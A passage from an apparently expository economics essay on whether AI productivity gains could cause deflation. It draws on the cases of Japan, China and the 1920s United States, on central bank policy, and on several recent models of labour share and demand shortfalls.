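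Japanese companies spent much of this period repaying loans, as Fisher's debtors did, but the government borrowed and spent more. Its gross debt rose from about 100 per cent of GDP in 1997 to over 220 per cent in 2012. Prices fell slowly for years, and government borrowing probably helped to prevent a deflationary spiral by replacing some of the spending that companies had cut.

Weak demand explains most of Japan's deflation. Output per person grew by only 6 per cent in total between 1991 and 2000, compared with 26 per cent in the United States. A surge in productivity should have made it grow faster. Unemployment rose from 3.4 per cent in 1997 to 5.4 per cent in 2002, and the central bank had cut its interest rate almost to zero by 1999. Much of the slowdown came before consumer prices started to fall, so deflation cannot have caused all of it. This order fits Borio and colleagues' view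 that falling asset prices do the main damage.

They also point out that Japan did better after 2000 than its reputation suggests. Output per person grew by 10 per cent between 2000 and 2013, compared with 12 per cent in the United States. Output per person of working age grew by more than 20 per cent, about twice as much as in the United States. This second figure slightly overstates Japan's performance, because it includes the output of people over 64 but leaves them out of the population. Still, the economy grew despite mild deflation.

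Since then, rising prices in Japan have made old debts smaller relative to income. Consumer prices rose by about 3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. Nominal GDP passed 600 trillion yen in 2024, up from about 500 trillion in 2012. Gross government debt fell from almost 260 per cent of GDP in 2020 to below 240 per cent in 2024, even though the government was still borrowing and real growth was slow.

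### China since 2023: cheap goods and a property slump

China's recent deflation shows up more clearly in producer prices than in consumer prices. By official figures, consumer prices rose by 0.2 per cent in both 2023 and 2024 and did not change in 2025. Producer prices fell by 3.0, 2.2 and 2.6 per cent in those three years. The GDP deflator, which covers the prices of everything the economy produces, also fell in each year. In 2025 it fell by about 1 per cent, because real GDP grew by 5 per cent but nominal GDP by only about 4 per cent.

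New borrowing drives the increase in China's debt ratio, but falling prices make the increase much larger. The debts of Chinese households, companies and governments came to about 290 per cent of GDP at the end of 2024. Total credit was growing by about 8 per cent a year, twice as fast as nominal GDP, which adds about 11 percentage points to the ratio each year. If prices had risen by 2 per cent instead of falling by 1 per cent, nominal GDP would have grown by about 7 per cent, and the same credit growth would have added only about 3 points.

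Cheaper production is part of the reason for the fall in prices. Chinese manufacturers have cut the cost of electric cars, batteries and solar panels, and have built factories faster than demand has grown. An earlier fall in China's producer prices had lasted 47 months by February 2016. Eichengreen and colleagues explain that people saw it as harmless while productivity was growing by 6 per cent a year, because firms could cut prices and stay profitable. That reasoning became less convincing as growth slowed.

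It fits the recent deflation even less well. Profits at large industrial firms fell in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Fierce competition could explain some of that fall, since it can force firms to pass all their savings from cheaper production on to buyers. But home prices have also been falling since 2021, and by the end of 2025 existing homes had lost roughly a fifth of their value, according to official figures. Families whose main asset is losing value have good reason to save more and spend less.

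Weak demand therefore looks like the larger cause, with cheaper production and excess capacity also contributing. China also has falling property prices and high private debt, the combination that Borio and colleagues found most damaging. It has so far avoided a general banking crisis, partly because the state controls the largest banks and can press them to renew loans.

### Few past deflations resemble an AI boom

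Most deflations in these studies happened before the Second World War, when debts were generally smaller relative to income. Of the four lasting deflations that Borio and colleagues count since the war, two were in Japan, one in Hong Kong and one in China. Only China's, which began in the late 1990s, came with rapid productivity growth, and China had much less debt then than it has now. So an average over hundreds of deflation years includes almost no cases in which a productivity surge lowered prices in an economy with as much debt as today's.

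The United States in the 1920s may be the closest case. Bordo and Filardo class 1921–29 as a good deflation, a period when cars, telephones, radios and refrigerators spread quickly. Borio and colleagues describe strong productivity growth, low or negative inflation, and a boom in credit and asset prices before the crash of 1929. American prices rose slightly between 1923 and 1926, so falling prices added little to the real burden of debt during the boom. The danger came from how much people borrowed while they expected the boom to last.

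A study that ends the good deflation in 1929 and starts an ugly one that year treats the boom and the crash as separate events. But if borrowing in the 1920s helped cause the slump, the good deflation was more harmful than its growth figures suggest.

These studies also measure only average output per person, so they would record healthy growth in a year when profits rose and indebted workers lost pay.

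## Models in which AI raises spending as well as output, and the part central banks play

Under the gold standard, no institution had the job of keeping the price level steady, and a central bank that cut interest rates too far risked losing its gold to other countries. Today's central banks do not have to exchange their money for gold, and most of those in rich countries have an inflation target of about 2 per cent. If AI made production cheaper, such a central bank would respond roughly as follows:

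1. Firms' costs fall, and inflation drops below 2 per cent.
2. The central bank cuts its interest rate.
3. Households and firms borrow more, and banks create new deposits when they lend.
4. Total spending rises, so firms have less reason to cut prices.
5. The central bank keeps its rate low until inflation is back at 2 per cent.

Some things could still become much cheaper. Suppose AI lowers the prices of services that account for a fifth of all spending by 10 per cent. That takes 2 percentage points off inflation, so other prices have to rise by 5 per cent on average for the overall price level to rise by 2 per cent. The central bank cannot choose which prices or whose incomes rise, but it has a strong influence on total spending. Lower costs would therefore lead to lower prices across the board, as McWilliams argues, only if central banks failed to control inflation, which is one of their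 main tasks, or chose a different goal.

### Two productivity booms in which prices kept rising

American output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973, nearly twice as fast as in the next two decades. Consumer prices rose by about 2.7 per cent a year in those years. In Japan, output grew by about 10 per cent a year in the 1960s and consumer prices rose by 5 or 6 per cent. Foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold until 1971, but this link was too weak to stop spending from growing faster than output.

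These decades are good evidence that fast productivity growth does not by itself lower the price level, but weaker evidence that a central bank can hold inflation at 2 per cent during a boom, because no central bank had an inflation target until New Zealand's adopted one in 1990. Policymakers also made damaging mistakes. In the speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) recalls that the Fed overestimated productivity growth in the 1970s and let inflation take hold.

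Computers and the internet raised American productivity growth again in the late 1990s. Between 1996 and 2000, total money income grew by about 6 per cent a year and output by a little over 4 per cent, so prices rose by slightly less than 2 per cent. President Trump's advisers credit Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, with fuelling the boom through low interest rates. Fortune (2026) calls this account "incomplete at best", and Musalem's figures support that judgement. Greenspan's Fed held off raising rates while the economy grew unusually fast, but its rate stayed above 5 per cent even as underlying inflation fell from about 3 per cent towards 2, so the real interest rate was above 3 per cent. The Fed cut its rate in 1998 because of a financial crisis spreading from Asia and Russia, and started raising it again within a year.

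Factors other than productivity also helped hold prices down. Musalem lists expanding world trade, smaller government deficits, lower military spending after the Cold War and a recession in Asia that made raw materials cheaper. By 1999 Greenspan was worried about inflation rising. *Is higher productivity inflationary or disinflationary?*, by Ambrosino, Chan and Tenreyro, describes a speech in which he warned that rising share prices were encouraging people to increase their spending faster than productivity was growing. Inflation then rose until the recession of 2001.

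Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argues that an unexpected productivity boom, as in 1995, leaves room for lower interest rates, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). He adds that once everyone expects the boom to continue, as in 1999, people spend their future gains early, and the central bank may have to raise rates.

### The limit on interest rate cuts

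A central bank can raise spending by cutting its interest rate only until the rate reaches its lower bound, which can be slightly below zero. In the 2010s, a few European central banks set negative rates, as low as −0.75 per cent in Switzerland.

A central bank can offset more deflationary pressure if its interest rate starts higher. Many economic models assume that it cuts its rate by 1.5 percentage points for each point that inflation falls below target. The cut has to be larger than the fall in inflation to lower the real interest rate and give people a new reason to spend. If a central bank follows this rule with a 2 per cent target and a starting rate of 4 per cent, its rate reaches zero when inflation is about −0.7 per cent. If it starts at 1 per cent, its rate reaches zero when inflation is still about 1.3 per cent.

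Reaching the limit does not make deflation certain. The Fed kept its rate close to zero from the end of 2008 until December 2015, and average consumer prices fell in only one of those years, 2009. It also bought large amounts of bonds to lower long-term interest rates and promised to keep its own rate low. Kevin Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026. In his August speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) said such measures may suit genuine crises but the Fed should otherwise use them sparingly, if at all. A gentle fall in prices caused by cheaper production might not look like a crisis.

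### One productivity gain, three timings

AI's effect on inflation and the natural rate depends on when people expect the gains to arrive. That timing therefore also affects how much room a central bank has to cut interest rates. Ambrosino and her colleagues show this with a model of a small country in *Productivity and inflation dynamics* (2026), a Bank of England working paper. Firms in the model produce services and traded goods. Services, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, sell only at home and make up 70 per cent of household consumption. The world market largely determines the prices of traded goods. The central bank follows the 1.5-point rule, and productivity in one of the two sectors rises by 10 per cent.

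In models of this type, the natural rate depends on how fast people expect their consumption to grow. A simplified version of the formula is:

natural rate ≈ reward for waiting + σ × expected growth of consumption

The reward for waiting is the interest that savers would want even if their consumption stayed constant. The number σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If the reward is 2 per cent and σ is 1, the natural rate is 3 per cent when expected growth is 1 per cent, and 5 per cent when expected growth is 3 per cent. People who expect to be much richer later want to borrow and spend now, and they will wait only if the interest rate is higher.

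In the first case, productivity in services jumps by 10 per cent and then gradually returns to its old level. Wages rise by less than productivity, so services cost less to produce. Households know the gain will fade, so they increase their spending only a little. Inflation falls because supply has grown more than demand. The natural rate also falls, because people expect their consumption to drop back.

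If the same jump is permanent, households realise they will be richer for good and spend much more straight away. Their spending pushes up wages, which offsets part of the fall in costs. Inflation still falls, but by much less. The natural rate hardly changes, because consumption rises at once and people do not expect it to grow much faster afterwards.

The result reverses if productivity rises to the new level gradually. Households spend more because they expect higher incomes, and firms invest because they expect higher sales, before most of the extra output arrives. Inflation rises even though services are becoming cheaper to produce. The natural rate also rises, so a central bank that leaves its interest rate unchanged adds to the inflation.

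| How the 10 per cent gain arrives | Inflation if it is in services | Natural rate if it is in services | Inflation if it is in traded goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, then fades | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| At once and for good | Falls slightly | Little changed | Rises |
| Gradually and for good | Rises | Rises | Falls |

"Falls" in the table means inflation drops below its normal rate for a time. It then returns to normal, because a single gain in productivity lowers costs only once.

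### Why the results reverse for traded goods

A country that produces more services has to sell them to its own residents, so their price drops. A small country that produces more traded goods can sell them abroad at roughly the old price. The gain then goes mainly to higher wages, which restaurants and hairdressers must match to keep their staff. Since their productivity has not improved, they raise their prices.

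If the productivity gain raises service prices by 5 per cent and lowers traded goods prices by 2 per cent, and services make up 70 per cent of consumption, the price level rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2, or 2.9 per cent. The same process occurred in Japan in the 1960s, when productivity grew fastest in manufacturing. Wholesale prices rose by only about 1 per cent a year, while consumer prices, which include services, rose much faster.

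When productivity in traded goods rises gradually, currency traders anticipate the gain and buy the country's currency immediately, which strengthens it and makes imports cheaper. Workers and machines move between industries much more slowly, so the costs of services rise only modestly at first. The fall in import prices outweighs this increase, so inflation falls.

Ambrosino and colleagues do not describe how the natural rate moves in the traded-goods cases. The formula suggests the same pattern as for services, because households' consumption again depends on whether the gain fades, arrives at once or builds up. If so, a gradual gain in traded goods would raise the natural rate while inflation was falling, giving the central bank conflicting signals.

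It is unclear which column of the table fits AI, but the services columns are probably the better guide for the world as a whole. In those columns, the outcome depends on whether spending runs ahead of production. AI resembles a gain in traded goods in that software, accounting and customer support often cross borders, while haircuts and restaurant meals are among the things it changes least. But the model takes world prices as given, which is reasonable only if one small country becomes more productive. If AI lowers costs everywhere, world prices fall too, and currencies cannot all rise against one another.

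The need for new equipment is another reason to expect spending to come early. According to the paper, firms may invest less if a technology works with machines they already own, but they have to invest first if it requires new ones. AI needs data centres, chips and power, so it is closer to the second case, at least for now.

Inflation could nevertheless stay low for years if the gains kept surprising people, a possibility Ambrosino and colleagues mention in a footnote. Households that underestimate each improvement don't raise their spending in advance, so supply stays ahead of demand. This is plausible for AI, which Warsh observed in August had progressed faster than even its evangelists predicted a couple of years earlier.

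### How much do people expect?

In a 2024 model by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, AI raises productivity for years, and whether inflation first rises or falls depends on whether households foresee the gains. If they do not, their consumption rises only modestly at first, so output grows faster than spending and inflation falls. Inflation rises later, once households receive higher wages. If households fully foresee the gains, they spend more from the beginning and inflation rises immediately. Their extra spending also leaves fewer resources for investment, so output grows more slowly at first.

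Aldasoro and colleagues thought the first outcome more likely, because people had been slow to recognise the effects of earlier technologies such as electricity. Their reasoning was fair in 2024, but investors have since put enormous sums into AI because they expect future profits. Households may be less confident, since someone who fears losing a job to AI has good reason to save even if the economy is about to grow.

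Aldasoro and colleagues partly account for this. The longer displaced workers take to find new jobs, the less they consume and the more AI lowers inflation. Some of them might never find work again. But the brief cites estimates that AI would add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is too little on its own to cancel inflation of 2 per cent and cause deflation. Economists made those estimates in 2023 and 2024, however, when AI could do much less than it can now.

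### What happens if the gains never come

The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) uses a model of the American economy to simulate what happens when households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters. Even before productivity rises, households consume more because they expect higher incomes, and firms invest a little more. Output and inflation both go up, and the Fed raises its interest rate in response.

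The experiment then compares three outcomes:

- **The gains arrive and the Fed has raised its rate.** The economy can produce more, inflation falls back towards 2 per cent and the Fed cuts its rate.
- **The gains arrive but the Fed has kept its rate constant.** Output and inflation jump by much more at the start. Inflation then stays above target even after productivity improves, because the natural rate has gone up and the unchanged interest rate stimulates spending more than before.
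- **The gains do not arrive.** Output and investment growth drop abruptly in the fourth quarter. Inflation stays high, since people have been spending as if the economy could produce more than it can, and the Fed keeps its rate above normal while growth is weak.

None of these outcomes is deflation, but the last would still be bad for many debtors. Inflation would reduce the real value of their debts, but people who had borrowed in expectation of higher incomes would not get those incomes, and anyone who needed a new loan would pay a high interest rate. In McWilliams's terms, borrowers would default because of their incomes while prices kept rising.

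The combination of weak growth and high inflation depends on the model. A failed boom could also lower share prices, bankrupt companies and make banks afraid to lend, which would reduce spending further. Inflation might then fall quickly. The experiment is more convincing about the early phase, when spending rises in anticipation of productivity gains, than about what would happen if those gains fell short.

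### Connolly's warning: demand may fall when supply arrives

Deflationary pressure may come after the investment boom ends, even if the technology works well. Connolly (2026), in *Central Bankers Beware*, argues that interest rates have to rise during such a boom. In his example, a castaway who wants to build a ladder has to spend less time gathering food or working on other projects, but can consume more once the ladder is finished. In a modern economy, the people who build are rarely the ones who cut back, so interest rates have to rise for someone to postpone spending.

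If the interest rate does not rise, spending first exceeds what the economy can produce and later falls short of it. Suppose an economy can produce 100 a year and ordinarily spends the same amount. Companies then spend an extra 5 a year on data centres, so demand is 105 and prices rise. After two years the data centres are finished and the economy can produce 108. The extra investment stops, and household spending has grown by only 3. Demand is now 103, 5 less than the economy can produce, so firms start to cut prices.

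Connolly believes this happened around 2000, when companies suddenly realised there would be no buyers for much of the capacity they were building. The figures for the following years broadly support him. Productivity kept growing fast, but the Fed had to cut its rate from 6.5 per cent at the end of 2000 to 1 per cent by the middle of 2003, and underlying inflation fell from nearly 3 per cent to little more than 1 per cent. The United States avoided deflation, but the Fed had only one percentage point left to cut.

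Connolly also blames the low rates for the rise in house prices and lending that led to the crisis of 2007–09. Many economists put more weight on careless lending, but low rates do encourage borrowing, and a central bank that uses them to prevent deflation may leave people with larger debts when the next downturn comes.

Connolly thinks the swing could be smaller this time. Consumers were very confident in 1999, but many people now fear for their jobs and are spending less. This leaves more resources for building data centres, just as the castaway's restraint did for the ladder. But the castaway owns the ladder and benefits from it, whereas a worker who saves out of fear may earn less once the data centres are running. Spending could then fall short of output by even more.

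### Would AI justify lower interest rates?

In late 2025, before he became chair of the Fed, Warsh wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force" (quoted in Levin, 2026, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*). According to Blockworks, he thinks that investment in AI will raise measured prices over the next year and that higher productivity will lower them later. GlobeSt (2026) quotes him as saying that productivity gains come before wage gains, so he also expects workers to benefit.

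Warsh calls the Fed's 2 per cent goal "a firm, fixed target", so his argument implies that the Fed could reach it with lower interest rates, not that prices would fall. In support of Warsh, the Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* argues that if the Fed underestimates what the economy can produce, high rates will discourage the investment and hiring that would let the economy produce more. The St. Louis Fed's economists acknowledge that their model leaves out this effect, and that higher rates could slow the adoption of AI.

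Other Fed officials see more reason for higher rates. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November 2026 that permanently faster productivity growth could make firms want to invest more and so raise interest rates, even if inflation declined (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Musalem would restrain spending now and cut rates later if the gains arrived. He objects that cutting in advance requires faith in both the technology and the power of interest rates to speed it up. If the public came to doubt the inflation target, lenders would demand higher long-term rates, which would discourage investment. The Cato Institute's *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* calls Warsh's view "a forecast dressed as a framework" and warns that it could lead to premature cuts.

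As chair, Warsh has been more cautious than these critics feared. The Fed raised its rate in September 2026, when inflation was well above target. In August he said the size and timing of AI's effect on productivity were unknown, and in November he warned that disappointing returns on AI could lower share prices and raise unemployment.

The models support Warsh's critics for as long as companies are building and people are spending in anticipation. He could still be right about the following years if productivity repeatedly exceeded expectations. He could also be right for the less welcome reason that AI might, as Musalem notes, lower the natural rate by displacing workers and increasing inequality, since people with high incomes tend to save a larger share of what they earn. In that case interest rates would be low because many workers could not afford to spend.

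If rates do go up, borrowers will pay more interest even though prices are not falling. A household that owes twice its yearly income pays 8 per cent of that income in interest when the rate on its loan is 4 per cent, and 12 per cent when the rate is 6. If AI also raises its pay by an extra 2 per cent every year, its ratio of debt to income, before repayments, grows no faster than it did at the lower rate. But if its pay doesn't rise any faster, the household is worse off. For borrowers who do not share in the gains from AI, a central bank that prevents deflation may therefore replace the burden of falling prices with one of higher interest.

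### Selgin's proposal: let prices fall

Both sides of this dispute assume that the central bank should keep prices rising at a constant rate. The American economist George Selgin rejects that assumption. In *Less Than Zero*, he argues for a productivity norm, under which prices fall when production becomes cheaper and rise when it becomes more expensive. In the version he prefers, total money income grows only as fast as the economy's supply of labour and capital, so if productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, prices fall by about 2 per cent a year. Under this norm, American consumer prices would have roughly halved in the thirty years after the Second World War instead of almost tripling.

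One of Selgin's reasons is that fewer prices would have to change. In the earlier example, AI lowered the prices of a fifth of what people buy by 10 per cent, and the central bank had to get all other prices to rise faster to keep inflation at 2 per cent. Under his rule, it would leave the other prices alone. He also believes that when central banks create extra money to prevent harmless deflation, they encourage reckless borrowing, as he thinks the Fed did in the 1920s.

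A steady path of money income works like insurance for debtors. The table compares a 2 per cent inflation target with a rule that keeps money income growing by 4 per cent a year. In both cases, borrowers owe twice their yearly income at a fixed interest rate of 4 per cent. Money income would grow more slowly under Selgin's own rule, but the principle is the same.

| | Output grows by 5% | Output grows by 2% | Output shrinks by 1% |
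|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation target: growth of money income | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| Inflation target: change in debt ratio, before repayments | −0.06 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Money-income path: inflation | −1% | 2% | 5% |
| Money-income path: change in debt ratio, before repayments | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the inflation target, borrowers gain from a productivity boom and lose when the economy does badly. Under the money-income path, lenders share in these gains and losses, because the money they get back buys more in a boom and less in a bad year. The average borrower's debt ratio stays the same. Sheedy argues for steadying money income on these grounds, and that policy addresses Fisher's worry better than an inflation target does.

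But if a country adopted a lower path than people expected, borrowers with existing fixed-rate loans would lose. Central banks would also have to aim at a figure that statisticians publish late and often revise. No major central bank has adopted such a target.

The lower bound is a more serious difficulty. Selgin answers that fast productivity growth raises the natural rate, so falling prices need not push interest rates to zero. In the formula above, with σ equal to 1, an extra 3 percentage points of expected consumption growth raise the natural rate by 3 points. If expected inflation drops by 3 points at the same time, the central bank does not need to change its interest rate. This offset works only if ordinary people expect their consumption to grow. If the gains go mainly to owners who save them, the natural rate may not rise. Expected deflation could then bring the interest rate to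 zero, leaving the central bank no room to cut in a slump.

### One household, one wage and no defaults

Incomes cannot become more unequal in the model of Ambrosino and colleagues, because all households are alike and each receives a share of firms' profits. Workers can move between the two sectors without delay, so there is only one wage. Labour receives a fixed share of production costs, 80 per cent in services and 70 per cent in traded goods, so wages tend to rise with productivity. The model therefore excludes what worries McWilliams most, that the owners of AI will receive the pay for the work it does.

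Ambrosino and colleagues note in a footnote that their results could change if the gains went mostly to owners who save a lot, or if people saved more because they feared unemployment. The natural rate could then fall, and inflation could fall too unless the central bank cut its rate far enough. In their model the central bank can always do so, because the rule it follows has no lower bound.

The model also leaves out household debt that might not be repaid. People can trade bonds, but every borrower repays, no bank can fail, and no lender refuses a sound borrower. The model therefore cannot rule out a wave of defaults, even though its central banks keep prices rising steadily. If AI lowered a clerk's pay from $50,000 to $35,000, a $150,000 mortgage would go from three years' income to more than four. Inflation of 2 per cent a year would take about eighteen years to reduce the mortgage's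 real value by 30 per cent, the same proportion as the pay cut.

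## Models in which AI leaves too little spending

Suppose AI moves $100 of income from workers, who would have spent $90 of it, to owners, who spend $20. Consumer spending falls by $70, and saving rises by the same amount. Total spending stays the same only if companies borrow the extra savings and invest them in things like machines and buildings. Otherwise, firms can produce more but sell less, and growth deflation becomes the harmful kind, in which money income shrinks.

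### How a small shortfall becomes a slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study this mechanism in a model with two groups. Nine-tenths of the population are workers, who own nothing and spend all their wages. The richest tenth own all the capital and value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Machines do every task that technology allows, and capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do.

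In Fornaro and Wolf's main example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 per cent over a few years and lowers labour's from 60 to 57 per cent. Once firms have built the extra machines, the economy can produce 10 per cent more than before. Whether output rises that much depends on the central bank, which they first assume keeps the real interest rate unchanged. The table applies their equations to an economy whose output starts at 100.

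| | Before AI | AI arrives, firms still produce 100 | After firms adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Workers' income, all of it spent | 60 | 57 | 53.0 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 43 | 40 |
| Owners' spending, including investment | 40 | 42.3 | 40 |
| Total spending | 100 | 99.3 | 93.0 |

At first, spending falls short of output by 0.7. Firms respond by producing less, so workers earn and spend less, and firms also invest less because they expect lower sales. Output stops falling at 93, when owners' income is back to 40 and they spend all of it. The final loss of output is about ten times the initial shortfall.

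Output falls and workers receive a smaller share of it, so their income drops by about 12 per cent. Employment drops by about 13 per cent, while owners' income does not change. Each firm automates to cut its own costs, but together the firms reduce sales for all of them. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity.

The slump is so large partly because the model's workers have no savings and the central bank does nothing to help. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict such a slump, and they call their choice of numbers "highly speculative". They also note that AI might raise spending if it sped up scientific discovery, since people would then expect faster growth.

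In the paper's wage equation, money wages fall by about 0.1 per cent a year for each 1 per cent that employment is below normal. A 13 per cent shortfall would therefore lower wages, and eventually prices, by about 1.4 per cent a year. Prices are normally constant in the model, so this would be deflation. In an economy with normal inflation of 2 per cent, the same pressure would leave inflation at about 0.6 per cent, which is disinflation.

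### Inflation first, low interest rates later

Fornaro and Wolf then assume that the central bank keeps everyone employed. In the long run, output rises from 100 to 110. The labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent, but workers' income rises from 60 to 62.7. Workers still spend less in the early years, because the labour share drops before firms have built the machines that raise output.

The real interest rate in this boom starts above its old level and later falls below it. Firms invest heavily from the beginning because they expect the central bank to keep sales strong in later years. The policy therefore depends on firms believing that the central bank will cut rates later.

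Keeping everyone employed causes inflation at first, even though productivity is rising. In the model's first year, the labour share drops from 60 to 58.5 per cent and output hardly grows. Firms will keep all their workers only if real wages fall by a little over 2 per cent. Employers rarely cut money wages, so prices have to rise instead. If the central bank prevents this inflation, unemployment rises. A worker with a mortgage would get little relief from the higher prices, because their money wage has barely changed.

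In later years, the lower bound on interest rates becomes the problem. Once the investment boom ends, weak spending by workers pulls down the natural rate. Fornaro and Wolf assume that safe bonds initially pay a real rate of 0.5 per cent, so even a small fall can push the natural rate below zero. The central bank then cannot cut rates far enough to prevent unemployment and weak investment.

This part of the model probably exaggerates the danger from a 3-point fall in the labour share. For simplicity, Fornaro and Wolf assume that the real interest rate cannot fall below zero. A central bank that keeps inflation at 2 per cent can lower the real rate to about minus 2 per cent, and the rate required in the simulation is only slightly below zero. The limit would matter more if the labour share fell much further, or if the central bank had let inflation fall to zero.

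### A shrinking consumer market could slow AI itself

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has published a model of how the same problem could develop over several decades. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment and shrink the consumer market that rewards new AI products. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes how this works. Before automating another task, a firm compares the cost with the profits it expects. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend, so those profits shrink as automation spreads. At some point the next task is no longer worth automating, even though the technology could do it.

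The BIS report gives four scenarios:

| | Output growth | Labour share | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Higher than in a demand bottleneck | Unchanged |
| Limited productivity boost | Rises by a constant amount | Higher than in a demand bottleneck | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% a year | Falls substantially | Rises, then falls below its old level |
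| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |

In the last scenario, output grows explosively although workers receive almost none of it, so a falling labour share does not have to stop growth. The outcome depends on how much of AI companies' profits comes from consumers, how quickly competition reduces those profits, and how soon AI products and equipment become obsolete. If AI companies could earn enough by selling to one another and to other investors, they would depend less on workers' spending.

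Inflation pressure rises and falls with the natural rate, so the demand bottleneck would eventually lower inflation. But like Fornaro and Wolf's boom, the bottleneck scenario starts with strong investment and higher interest rates, so a few years of inflation during an AI boom would not rule out weak demand later. Even in the bottleneck, the economy keeps growing, though more slowly than it would have without AI.

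### Why firms would automate anyway

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why companies may not hold back from layoffs even if they can see that layoffs will lose them customers. In their model, several firms sell the same product, and each decides how many of its workers to replace. The firm that automates a job keeps all the savings in wages but shares the loss of customers with its competitors.

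Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same job for $30, so the firm saves $70. The displaced worker replaces 30 per cent of the lost pay with other income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's product. The industry then loses 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35, of sales. If ten equal firms share that loss, each loses only $3.50. Suppose also that the cost of adapting the firm to AI rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest.

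| | Ten firms decide separately | Ten firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per automated job | $70 | $70 |
| Lost sales that each decision takes into account | $3.50 | $35 |
| Share of jobs automated | 66.5% | 35% |
| Extra profit, averaged over all original jobs | $1.16 | $6.13 |

A firm that held back on automation would still lose customers because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would miss the savings. Firms therefore automate almost twice as many jobs as would be best for them as a group, and most of the extra profit disappears. More competition makes this worse. Better AI does too, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals, but when they all try, none gains market share.

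In the main version of the model, the industry's output does not change, so prices fall when spending on its products falls. This resembles the deflation of a slump more than growth deflation, although firms' costs also fall. But the model covers one industry and assumes that owners spend none of their profits there, and money that leaves the industry might increase sales elsewhere. The model is good evidence that foresight alone would not stop firms from automating too much, but weaker evidence about total spending in an economy.

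### How much income could workers lose by 2030?

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) quantify the change in workers' income in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September. In the paper's model, "cognitive" jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices are separate from all other work, which AI does not directly affect before 2030.

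In the modest-change scenario, US output in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and unemployment is only 0.1 percentage points higher. With substantial change, output is 8.3 per cent higher. With extreme change, output is 32 per cent higher and growing by 15 per cent a year, because AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

Only the extreme scenario would test McWilliams's argument. The labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is 34 per cent higher. A cognitive worker who would have owed three years' pay therefore owes about 3.4 years' pay, if inflation is the same with or without AI. An electrician who would also have owed three years' pay owes only about 2.2.

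Workers as a group lose little. If output without AI is set at 100, workers receive 60. In the extreme scenario, output is 132 and workers receive 45 per cent of it, or about 59. Owners' income rises from 40 to about 73. Almost all the extra output therefore has to be sold to capital owners or to companies that invest.

The model assumes that total spending keeps up with output. It leaves out slowly adjusting prices and the fall in demand that layoffs could cause, so it cannot produce the slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe. It also leaves out financial crises. If spending fell short of output, unemployment would be higher and wages lower than the model estimates.

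Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, its spread and the time displaced workers would need to find new jobs. The median answers imply a path close to the substantial change scenario, in which output in 2030 is about 8 per cent higher and cognitive employment about 4 per cent lower. The scenarios differ mostly after 2027, so mild effects on jobs so far are consistent with all three.

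### Would output actually shrink?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas asks what it would take for the whole economy to contract. The essay starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. The machines could produce 10,000 items, but they produce only 200 because the workers can't pay for any.

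Imas turns the story into a simple formula:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average propensity to consume)

Baseline spending is what people would spend whatever their income. Imas sets it at 38 and assumes that workers spend 90 per cent of extra income and owners 20 per cent. With a labour share of 60 per cent, people spend an average of 62 per cent of extra income. Output is baseline spending divided by the share left unspent, so it is 38/0.38, or 100. If the labour share falls to 5 per cent, people spend an average of only 23.5 per cent of extra income. Imas assumes that lower prices raise baseline spending slightly, to 40, so output is 40/0.765, or about 52.

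Imas nevertheless thinks that AI will probably not shrink the economy, partly because the labour share would have to fall so far. The formula does not fully support that reason. With baseline spending at 40, output falls once the labour share drops below about 57 per cent. If cheaper goods raised baseline spending to 57, the labour share could drop to about 33 per cent before output fell. The outcome depends at least as much on how strongly people respond to lower prices, and on what happens to owners' savings, as on the labour share.

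#### Investment and owners' spending

In the simple formula, owners' savings pay for no investment. Imas relaxes this assumption in another example, where investment is initially 15 per cent of output. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50 per cent to keep output from falling. It would be hard to find that many profitable projects in any economy, but a smaller fall in the labour share would require a much smaller increase in investment.

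AI companies are currently investing their profits rather than leaving them idle. The BIS expects the five largest owners of data centres to spend over $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025 and 2026 combined, and says these plans are growing faster than the companies' earnings. The BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy* (2026) adds that companies are borrowing a growing share of the money. This investment supports demand now, but it will continue only if someone eventually buys what the data centres produce.

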